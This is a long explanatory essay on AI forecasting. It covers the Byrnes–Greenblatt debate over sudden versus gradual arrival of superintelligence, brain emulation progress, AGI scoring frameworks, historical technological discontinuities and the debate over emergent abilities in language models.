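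Byrnes's own numbers make this more plausible. If the finished algorithm needs 2 × 10^22 operations, a version a thousand times less efficient needs about as many as training GPT-4 did, and several companies can already run far more than that. So a useful but inefficient version would come first unless the companies ignored the idea or the incomplete algorithm failed at any scale. Greenblatt thinks that making the algorithm a thousand times more efficient is the slow step Byrnes couldn't identify.

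The large clusters could also make a jump more likely. A laboratory that had tested a new algorithm only on small problems could give it ten thousand times more computing power in its next run. Outsiders would see no intermediate systems before the finished product. Greenblatt's argument works best if developers increase the scale in several steps and sell the systems they produce along the way.

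He also expects people to combine the new algorithm with LLMs. Developers could add the weak early version to an existing system, where it would look like another improvement to a familiar product. They could also train the new system on human data, even if brains don't learn that way. Greenblatt suggests using 10^26 operations to train it to imitate the best data available, which is about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. The system would then become useful earlier and at a lower level of underlying ability.

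A simple algorithm can also take a long time to get right. Greenblatt says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but they took many years of research to develop, and he thinks the brain looks more complex.

Another commenter returned to evolution, arguing that natural selection can only keep changes that help at the time, so each innovation in the brain must have been useful by itself, and researchers who rediscover them one by one should get something useful each time. But researchers may not rediscover them in the same order. Another commenter replied that engineers developed the steam engine from cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

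### Crossing the human range in Go

Byrnes and Greenblatt both appeal to Go but draw different lessons from it. Go programs took many years to improve from weak amateur play to the level of the best professionals. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat a professional who had given it a head start of four stones, which is a large handicap. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, without a handicap. AlphaGo had begun by imitating human games, but AlphaGo Zero, which came the year after, used none.

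Progress within a single training run can be much faster than that. Greenblatt notes that one version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat better than the best between hours 15 and 40. Its Elo rating rose from 2,400 to 4,000, and a player 1,600 points ahead should win about 9,999 games in 10,000. This appears to have taken less than three times the computing power, but he thinks that figure is mislading because the final version used a larger network and trained for far longer, and progress within one run can look faster than progress between well-designed runs.

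He prefers to measure ability in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people's abilities vary. He places a skilled Go player 2 standard deviations above the median player, and strongly superhuman play 7.5 above the median, or 3 above the best human. AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. From this he estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times more computing power.

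He expects AI in general to improve more slowly than that around the level of top humans, by about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing power. He thinks a gain of 4 to 6 standard deviations is possible but unlikely. If g is the gain per tenfold increase, covering 5.5 standard deviations takes 10^(5.5/g) times as much computing power. The last column below assumes that effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate.

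| Gain per tenfold increase, in standard deviations | Increase needed | Time at tenfold growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the fast case he thinks unlikely) | 13 times | 1.1 years |
| 3 (middle of the range for AlphaZero) | 68 times | 1.8 years |
| 1.2 (what he expects) | 38,000 times | 4.6 years |

The answer therefore depends heavily on an unknown quantity for an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. Even the AlphaZero rate is compatible with Byrnes's two years, but it is much harder to reconcile with a single week unless the developers have a lot of spare computing power and use it all at once.

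Go is also an unusually easy subject for this kind of learning. The rules are exact, the program can play millions of games against itself, and losing does no harm. A system that had to learn how to run a company would get slower and less reliable feedback.

### Byrnes's answers

Byrnes replied that his claim begins only when the new AI does something impressive that LLMs can't do. Many incomplete versions may come before that point, and may work badly, without contradicting his claim. He also doubts that developers could attach useful parts of the brain to LLMs. In his view, the cortex does the important work, and LLM developers already know and use the other techniques that researchers have found in the brain.

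On imitation, he asked readers to picture a module in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say. He thinks it would hinder her understanding. Greenblatt answered that LLMs don't use human data this way, since training on a lot of miscellaneous computer code makes them better at many other tasks. He added that the brain's own algorithm doesn't have to benefit from imitation, as long as developers can use the data somehow. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger, because the module is a poor analogy for current LLMs and developers have strong commercial reasons to look for a way to combine the algorithm with human data.

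Byrnes also drew an imperfect analogy between LLMs and the Go programs before AlphaGo, and between the new AI and AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that the older programs were already decent players, so the analogy implies that LLMs would automate a large share of human work before a new system overtook the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources. That future still includes a jump, but the new system would not come from a small group in a basement or arrive in a world that looks like today's.

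Even so, Byrnes thinks at least one step to ASI would be enormous if mediocre AGIs came first and brilliant ones later. Suppose capability rises a millionfold by some measure. If that happens in five steps, at least one must multiply capability by about 16 or more, while in twenty steps the largest could be as small as a doubling. Byrnes thinks such a gradual rise is implausible. But products do sometimes improve in that many steps, and LLM companies have released new models every few months.

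The two men disagree less about LLMs than their exchange might suggest. Greenblatt thought there was a 65% chance that LLMs would basically scale to AGI, or to the full automation of AI research, if AGI came before 2035. For ASI he guessed about 30%. But he gave 3% to the basement scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to ASI in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. He gave 10% to a sudden gain, equal to at least two years of ordinary progress, happening before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% to one happening at any point before extremely powerful ASI.

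He also counted the huge investment in AI as evidence for the gradual view, because that view had predicted it. He thought it should shift the odds by about two to one, so someone who had been 50% confident in the sudden view would drop to 33%, and someone who had been 90% confident would drop only to 82%.

### A new paradigm on the old trend

AGI may not arrive suddenly even if Byrnes is right that it needs a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that a new paradigm would most likely start wherever LLMs stop working and then improve at the same rate. Leading laboratories have little reason to take a risk on alternatives while larger LLMs keep improving. If that improvement stopped, they would spend a few confusing months trying the proposals they already had, and progress would resume with whichever one worked.

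The post also uses Lindy's Law to estimate roughly when the next paradigm will arrive. Lindy's Law is a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for t years will probably last for about t more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than x further years is t/(t + x). Transformers appeared nine years ago, so by this rule there is a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Byrnes has suggested 5 to 25 years for his own paradigm, though he admits that nobody knows.

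Transformers fit the gradual pattern fairly well. They replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM, and their advantage over it grew as developers trained larger models. People working with small models saw an improvement over something that already worked. Byrnes would answer that transformers imitate human text just as LSTMs did, so the switch between them is weak evidence about a switch to AI that doesn't rely on imitation.

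His small group would also have well-funded rivals. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes the work of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has promoted loosely brain-inspired designs for decades. His alternative, JEPA, compresses what it observes into a more abstract form and discards unnecessary detail, so it doesn't have to predict every word or pixel. If an approach like this succeeded, investors with billions at stake would want intermediate results, and probably products.

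### What Byrnes has written since

In *My AGI safety research* (December 2025), Byrnes repeats his main claim that the cortex runs a more powerful learning algorithm than LLMs do and that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar.

During his exchange with Greenblatt, Byrnes had asked what "algorithmic progress" in LLMs consisted of. If LLMs had become vastly more efficient through thousands of small discoveries over many years, brainlike AI might need a similar series of discoveries and so develop slowly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes says he thinks that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms as a whole become three times more efficient each year. Byrnes attributes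 much of the measured progress to better data, adjustments for particular hardware, and ways of counting that make it look larger.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that the 600 could be the product of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from adjustments to the hardware, and 8 from better data. He thinks most of the slow parts of this progress would disappear with the brainlike AI he describes, because it wouldn't depend on training data as LLMs do and would need so little computing power that researchers could test ideas very quickly.

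The breakdown is plausible, but he chose the factors partly to fit the total, and he says he has no experience training LLMs. He also doesn't consider the analogy very strong evidence either way. Even if he is right about LLMs, the conclusion depends on the claim that a brainlike AI needs little computing power, which Greenblatt doubts.

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that LLMs would never reach ASI and that people would find out "quite soon" whether he was right. As an example of what AI couldn't do, he gave writing a business plan, founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue, all without human help. No AI is publicly known to have done this as of October 2026. Hardly any human could pass this test alone, although Byrnes would let a group of AIs attempt it together. An LLM that failed it could still replace many employees.

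LLMs have done things that look much more like original thought. By the summer of 2026 they had produced new mathematics, including a result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be the same distance apart. Byrnes answered that mathematicians could quickly understand such results using concepts they already had. He contrasted this with the Go programs that surpassed centuries of human knowledge in three days. That is a real difference, but a human who proved the same results would get credit for original work.

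In June 2026 he also withdrew the suggestion that LLMs would "plateau". He now compares them to chess engines, which beat their predecessors every year or two but still only play chess. On this view, LLMs could keep setting records and still lack the ability that matters. He admits he struggles to turn this into concrete predictions about what LLMs won't be able to do. Another year in which LLMs improved rapidly and brainlike AI remained obscure would fit both his scenario and Greenblatt's.

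## Whether the path passes through humanlike AI

Byrnes expects researchers to reach superhuman AI by rediscovering how the brain learns. They might instead copy a whole human brain without understanding it. The first general AI would then be humanlike in every sense, with a particular person's range of abilities and inner workings, and it could probably do that person's desk job. Many forecasters expect AI to reach the human level by some other route and see no reason for it to stop there. AI may also never have a recognisable human level, because it will be far above people at some tasks while it is still below them at others.

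### Copying a brain

Robin Hanson made the case for brain emulations, which he calls "ems", in *The Age of Em* (2016). People could make one with three technologies: a scanner that records the features and connections of every brain cell, a model of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a computer fast enough to simulate all the cells together. None of these requires a theory of intelligence. An engineer can run an old video game on a new computer by reproducing what the old hardware did with each instruction, without knowing how the game works. Hanson thinks people could run a mind on a computer in the same way, without knowing how the mind works.

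He also thought ordinary AI research was slow. When he asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human-level ability in 20 years, they typically said 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years, so he expected ems to come first, probably within about a century. LLMs have made this estimate of AI progress look far too pessimistic. Emulation could still work if the estimate is wrong, but his claim that it would come first depends on the estimate.

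Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had already turned the idea into an engineering plan in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Their main difficulty was that nobody knew how much detail a faithful copy needs. They estimated that simulating the brain as a network of simple neurons would take about 10^18 operations per second, while modelling the electrical behaviour within each cell would take about 10^22. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, the simpler model would need a thousand H100s and the more detailed one ten million.

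Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, review what has happened since. They keep the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, and an emulation, which has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes. The work has several steps:

1. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain.
2. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. This destroys the brain.
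3. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
4. Programmers build a model with the same connections and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings.
5. They test the model on recordings they had held back, and in a virtual or robotic body.

Hanson is right that no step requires a theory of intelligence, but the fourth requires a theory of cells, which has so far been harder to get than the map.

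### How far emulation has got

Scientists have complete connectomes only for small animals. The table gives the position that Zanichelli and colleagues describe in 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring imaged in enough detail to see synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, in both sexes |
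| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain |

The best-known whole-brain model of the fly is surprisingly simple. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how Philip Shiu and colleagues built it in 2024. In simplified form, the voltage V of neuron i follows

τ · dVᵢ/dt = V₀ − Vᵢ + w · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · sⱼ(t − d)

The voltage drifts back towards a resting value V₀ at a rate set by τ. Each spike s from another neuron j pushes the voltage up or down after a delay d. The push depends on A, the number of synapses from j to i in the connectome, counted as negative if the synapses are inhibitory. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same τ, V₀, d and threshold, and found the constant w by trial and error.

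Even so, when the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons a fly needs to start feeding. But flies are a favourable case. Mineault points out that their wiring is much the same from one fly to the next and largely determines what the brain does, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning. A copy of a particular person would need to capture what that person had learned. The connectome records the number of synapses, but not their exact strengths and delays or the electrical properties of each neuron.

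Eon Systems says it has gone further. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon connected a model of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual fly body. In the company's video, described in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Eon published the code for the brain model, which comes from Shiu's 2024 paper, but it hadn't released the new part, the connection to the body, when The Decoder reported the claim. Shiu is a senior scientist at Eon and one of the five people who wrote the 2025 report on the field. Within two years, Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain, which has about 560 times as many neurons as the fly model.

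Interest grew in 2026 after the release of a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. The system has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so programmers can now connect a simulated brain to a simulated body more realistically. People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing video games, but Mineault says nobody has uploaded a fly. He looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't run the full loop from sensing to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, had practised a single song until it barely needed to see the blocks. In other projects, the programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and the controller produced the behaviour.

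The worm is the most discouraging case. It has only 302 neurons, and scientists published their wiring in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, forty years later, models of the worm reproduce some of its behaviour but predict only seconds ahead, and none includes neuropeptides, a large family of chemical signals. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in up to half of their synaptic connections, and nobody knows how much this matters. Since a complete wiring map hasn't been enough to model the worm fully, there is little reason to think one would be enough for a person.

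Mapping a mammal's brain would be a huge job. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 each, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated than a fish's. The largest human sample so far is a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed from an epilepsy patient. It contains about 16,000 cells, but the first release included only 104 that people had fully checked. Experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron. At that speed, a whole human brain would take 150 million people a year of full-time work. Better software has since cut error rates at least tenfold, so the labour needed should now be much lower, but it would still have to fall enormously before anyone could start.

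The limits on recording brain activity are harder to overcome. Microscopes can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, but only about twice a second, which is too slow to detect individual spikes. They also can't see much deeper than about a millimetre, because brain tissue scatters light. In people, surgeons have recorded around 100 neurons at a time with a single probe. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain cell by cell in the foreseeable future. Without such recordings, researchers would have to work out what each neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which they don't yet know how to do even in small animals.

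Computing power is a smaller obstacle. One team has run a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and another has run one of the human cerebellum, in which each simulated second took almost ten minutes. These were tests of what computers can handle. The teams had no human connectome to copy, so they filled in the connections between individual neurons from coarser anatomical data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, a model of a human brain would take up 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes and fit on 4,500 to 9,000 of the latest AI chips. Large AI companies already have many more chips than that.

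Emulation is therefore very unlikely to come before other powerful AI, unless progress in AI stops for decades. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Costs fell partly because AI now does most of the tracing that people used to do by hand. If this continues, superhuman AI might make brain emulation possible, in which case the humanlike minds would come after the superhuman ones.

### Passing the human level without stopping

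Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares AI to a train that probably won't stop, or even slow down, at "Humanville Station". The idea is that the human level of ability has no special importance for engineers, even though it matters to people. The methods that took a system from slightly below that level up to it should usually take the system slightly above it.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, mainly because the advantages of digital systems grow with computing power. An LLM can already process several books in seconds. With more chips, it can also reason for longer, follow more lines of thought at once and keep more in working memory, while people can't expand these abilities by adding hardware.

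They say this applies at least to groups of AIs. A single system might level off near the human level, but the number of copies would keep growing. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a laboratory that could run one human-level AI this year could run a thousand in three years and ten billion, more than the number of people, in ten. The increase could be much smaller, because developers may use the extra computing power for larger models or research.

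AI might slow down near the human level partly because so much of its training material comes from people. Results in mathematics suggest that training on checkable problems can avoid this slowdown. Genewein and colleagues list several results that AI systems have produced, including a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, can break down in finite time. Only some of the manuscripts come with proofs that a computer can check, so there may be mistakes among them.

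Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming more easily than in most other subjects. AI could therefore quickly surpass people in those two subjects but remain near or below human level for much longer in work where feedback is slow. In that case, AI would reach human level in different years for different kinds of work.

### Superhuman services instead of a humanlike agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that people want AI to do tasks, so they develop systems that provide services. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He thought forecasters were wrong to picture superintelligence as a single mind with goals of its own, as studies of the subject usually did. That idea began as an idealised model of human decision-makers.

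One of these services can be the development of new services. Suppose a hospital needs software that reads an unusual kind of scan. It orders the software from a development service, which collects the data, trains and tests a system, and delivers it. As AI takes over more of this process, developers can provide new services faster, including better development services. The collection could eventually cover nearly every task at a superhuman level. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services", and it never has to include anything that resembles a person.

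The argument relies on a distinction between learning and competence. A child learns quickly but can't do much yet, while a finished translation program may translate very well and learn nothing further. The two are hard to separate in people, who learn from the jobs they do, but AI developers can train a system in one place and run it in another. They can also pool the experience of many copies, as with self-driving cars, so that no single car has to learn everything itself.

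Drexler accepts that somebody could build a humanlike agent with broad goals. But he thinks it would offer little that AI services didn't already provide, and would probably appear in a world that already had superhuman abilities of every kind.

Events since 2019 only partly support him. Developers found that a single LLM trained on almost everything could translate, program and answer medical questions, often better than systems built for one of those tasks. Training one general model turned out to be a cheap way to provide many services. Companies also now sell agents that work on their own for hours, so his view that general agents would add little looks weaker than it did. But customers still mostly buy AI by the task, and a thousand copies of an LLM handling separate requests are more like his services than like a person with a career.

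### Scoring AI on human abilities

If AI had a human level, we should be able to find it with tests designed for people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth of its abilities and its skill at each. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by giving people many tests and working out which scores rise and fall together.

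The framework has ten abilities worth ten points each, and every ability has smaller parts with their own points. People grade the AI by hand on descriptions of tasks, using the best tests available at the time instead of a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also means that two graders may disagree.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
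|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for every part of mathematics, including calculus. It scored zero for storing memories, which was tested with questions about things like the name of somebody you met yesterday or what is on the grocery list. It also scored zero for visual reasoning, which includes imagining how a shape would look if it were rotated or folded. Ordinary adults do these things every day, even if they have forgotten calculus.

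The 30-point improvement was also uneven. Thirteen points came from mathematics and reasoning about new problems, and another six came from hearing, which GPT-4 didn't have. Three of the ten abilities didn't improve. If AI were simply moving up a human scale, all ten should have risen together.

The scores understate how uneven AI is, because each ability can earn at most ten points. GPT-5 had already reached the maximum in mathematics by doing roughly what a good student can do. A model that solved research problems no mathematician had solved would get the same ten. An AI could be superhuman at nine abilities, score zero on the tenth and still total 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

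They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which fits poorly with adding up the scores. Multiplying the ten scores instead would be too harsh, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero even though GPT-5 was clearly more useful. The right way to combine the scores depends on the job, because a personal assistant needs to remember last week but a translator doesn't.

Developers have worked around some of the gaps with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". An AI that can't store memories can reread a long record of earlier work every time it starts, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. The researchers say rereading is expensive and doesn't scale to work that needs weeks of accumulated context. That is a fair reason not to call it human memory, but people also rely on notebooks, and an employer may not care how an assistant remembers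 things as long as it does.

The test is also limited to English, leaves out physical skills and gives every ability the same weight, though the paper accepts that other weights would be reasonable. To score 100, an AI must master everything on the list, which many graduates could not do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, praises the framework for stating exactly which people it compares AI with, but notes that it does not specify whether an AI passes if it can do a task only when somebody prompts it.

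Hendrycks and colleagues published their scores in October 2025 and thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. Newer models have surely gained some points, but the mathematical results that Genewein and colleagues list wouldn't have raised their scores.

### What LLMs take from human text

LLMs might still be humanlike in a way these tests miss, because they learned from what people have written. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people take in and pass on information far more slowly than their brains process it, which forces them to form compact ideas of the world and of each other. A computer can send and receive vast amounts of data, so it might never need such ideas, or might form very different ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that LLMs seem to have picked up at least some human ideas from their training data.

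Some experiments support them. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Changde Du and colleagues showed AI models three objects at a time and had them pick the odd one out, over millions of trials covering 1,854 objects. The researchers used these choices to work out the dimensions along which the models compared objects. Many were easy for people to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food, and they partly matched patterns of activity in human brains.

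Qihui Xu and colleagues found an important limit the same year, in *Nature Human Behaviour*, when they compared how people and LLMs rate thousands of words. The ratings agreed well on properties such as how emotional a word is, less well on how things look or smell, and worst on which parts of the body people use to act on them. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that has read about things but never sensed or handled them. Training on images as well as text brought some models closer to people.

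Two systems can have similar ideas but work differently inside. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine an LLM trained on one person's diary. It could write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would most likely invent one. A true emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the brain that wrote it. GPT-5 showed a milder form of this problem, scoring zero out of four for avoiding made-up facts. One test question asks about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never happened.

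Human text probably also explains much of the uneven profile. Hendrycks and colleagues note that models are strongest where they have a lot of training data, such as in general knowledge, writing and mathematics. People have written very little about how they recognise a rhythm or rotate a shape in their heads. Training on human text is therefore partly why LLMs can have both quite humanlike ideas and a very unhuman mixture of abilities.

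### Whether "human-level AI" names a stage

If emulations came first, "human-level AI" would name a definite stage, because the first successful copy of a person would by definition be at that person's level. The stage might still be short. Hanson expected an economy of emulations to double about every month, and thought something else might replace it within a year or two. A typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so it would experience that period as one or two thousand years.

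If AI passes the human level without stopping, "humanlike AI" refers to a point on a scale of capability. Forecasters can debate when AI will reach that point, but it would be a mistake to plan for a long period in which AI is only about as capable as people.

If AI's abilities are uneven, even the date of AGI depends on the definition. Suppose AI catches up with people in one of ten abilities each year and keeps improving at all of them. Genewein and colleagues require the human level on most tasks, so they could announce AGI in the sixth year. Hendrycks and colleagues require it in all ten abilities, so they would wait until the tenth. The system would not be much like a person in either year. By the tenth, it would have been ahead of people in the first ability for nine years.

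Real progress is less regular than this, but current AI fits the uneven picture better than the other two. "Human-level" is a useful description of AI at a particular task, such as translating a contract, but it is probably misleading as the name of a period that AI must go through on the way to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some strategically important kinds of AI, including AI that can carry out all of AI research without human help, could arrive before or after AGI. If AI that can do this research arrived before AGI, a system that still failed parts of their test could build the first superhuman general AI.

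## What past technologies and AI's own record say about jumps

Both sides of the dispute appeal to the history of technology. Shah and colleagues say that large jumps are rare outside AI, while Yudkowsky compares AI to a nuclear reactor. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), Katja Grace and three colleagues tried to count the jumps in the historical record.

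### Measuring a jump in years

They measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 is a hundred years of progress in five, so the invention came 95 years early. In general:

jump = (new record − old record) / (earlier progress per year) − (years since the old record)

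If the records grow by a constant percentage each year, the same formula works with their logarithms. AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it equaled 10 to 100 years of progress on the earlier trend, and large if it equaled more. It called a jump "robust" if, in the researchers' judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

The study covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 of the 38 (32%) had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of the large, robust jumps.

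The 32% is much higher than the chance that an arbitrary technology will jump. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the study started from around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous. Suppose there are 1,000 trends in the world and 20 of them contain a large jump. If people remember 12 of them and suggest those along with 26 ordinary trends, the study will find jumps in 32% of its cases, although the true rate is 2%. AI Impacts therefore treats its figure as a loose upper bound. The study also missed some jumps because it covered certain trends for only a short time, but these probably don't offset the bias from how it chose its cases.

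| Event | What improved | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
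| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in recognising images | Under 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | No jump over 10 years |

The size of a jump depends on what one measures. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The size also depends on the trend one compares the jump with. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the SS Great Eastern, a ship that weighed about five times as much as any before it. It came around 400 years early if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if one fits the accelerating curve that warships of the time were following. Forecasters could similarly disagree about how early a new AI model came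 if some expect exponential progress and others expect faster growth.

Jumps were most common in measures of a single feature, such as height or size. Among the trends for products, 11 of the 16 that measured a single feature had a large jump, compared with none of the six that measured roughly how well a product did its job. These are small numbers, and several of the 16 are different ways of counting tall structures, but the pattern makes sense. It is easier to suddenly improve one feature than a whole product, because builders can sacrifice everything else. The Great Eastern, for example, was an enormous ship that ran at a loss for years.

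### The bomb and the aeroplane

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical match for what Byrnes expects. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best rating rose from roughly 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons had a rating of about 4,500, or eleven more doublings at once. At the earlier rate, those eleven doublings would have taken about 5,600 years, or about 7,000 based on AI Impacts' fuller data.

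Grace lists four possible explanations for the atomic bomb's jump. The bomb used a new physical phenomenon, the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, a bomb was already well worth building by the time physicists understood that it was possible, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass. Byrnes's missing algorithm would also be understood only once it was well worth building, and it might also have a threshold, but he expects it to need hardly any money. AI Impacts couldn't clearly show that early nuclear weapons gave more explosive power per dollar than conventional explosives, though its evidence was rather weak.

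The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped for a different reason, which is that planes became fast before they could fly far enough to cross. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way across. Then Alcock and Brown flew non-stop in about 16 hours, at around four times the average speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been improving for sixteen years by then. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, which liners didn't average until about 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean. But early planes flew just a few hundred feet. Planes then improved in both speed and range, and when their range reached about 1,600 miles, all their gains in speed showed up in the Atlantic record at once.

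The aeroplanes that crossed the Atlantic grew out of weaker ones through fairly steady progress, but anyone who followed only Atlantic crossings saw a jump. Similarly, AI's developers could see steady progress while an employer sees a jump, if AI can't yet do any of that employer's jobs.

A new method can also change the rate of progress. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. In 1986 researchers found the first of a new family of ceramic superconductors, which was theoretically surprising but not far above the trend. Another member of the family produced the large jump the next year, and the record then rose by about 5.7 degrees a year, fourteen times the old rate. This is a counterexample to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which suggests that progress would continue at the old pace under a new paradigm.

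### The dispute over emergent abilities

Large language models also seemed to make many small jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then do much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that such abilities might be a mirage. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they argued that all-or-nothing scoring produces the sharp rise, while the probabilities inside the model improve smoothly.

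The arithmetic of the ten-word answer applies to any task with ten steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes 0.6% of such tasks, one at 80% completes 11%, and one at 95% completes 60%. On a test of 100 tasks, the first model would more likely than not complete none, and researchers would report that it lacked the ability. The third model would then seem to have acquired the ability suddenly.

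But changing the scoring doesn't always remove the jump. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, using measures that give partial credit, and all three still showed a jump.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues gave a more fundamental reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which pointed out that a smooth measure can improve even if the model has learned nothing about the task. The Brier score, one of the measures critics had used, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On multiple-choice questions with four options that are equally likely to be correct, a model that always puts 100% on the first option scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, averaging 1.5. A model that always gives each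 option 25% scores 0.75, which is half the error, but neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Du and colleagues instead compare models by their pre-training loss, which is their average error in predicting the next piece of text. They call an ability emergent if it appears only in models whose loss is below a certain level, and they still find tipping points when they use continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews this work and a third explanation, from Lu and colleagues. They attribute the apparent jumps to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

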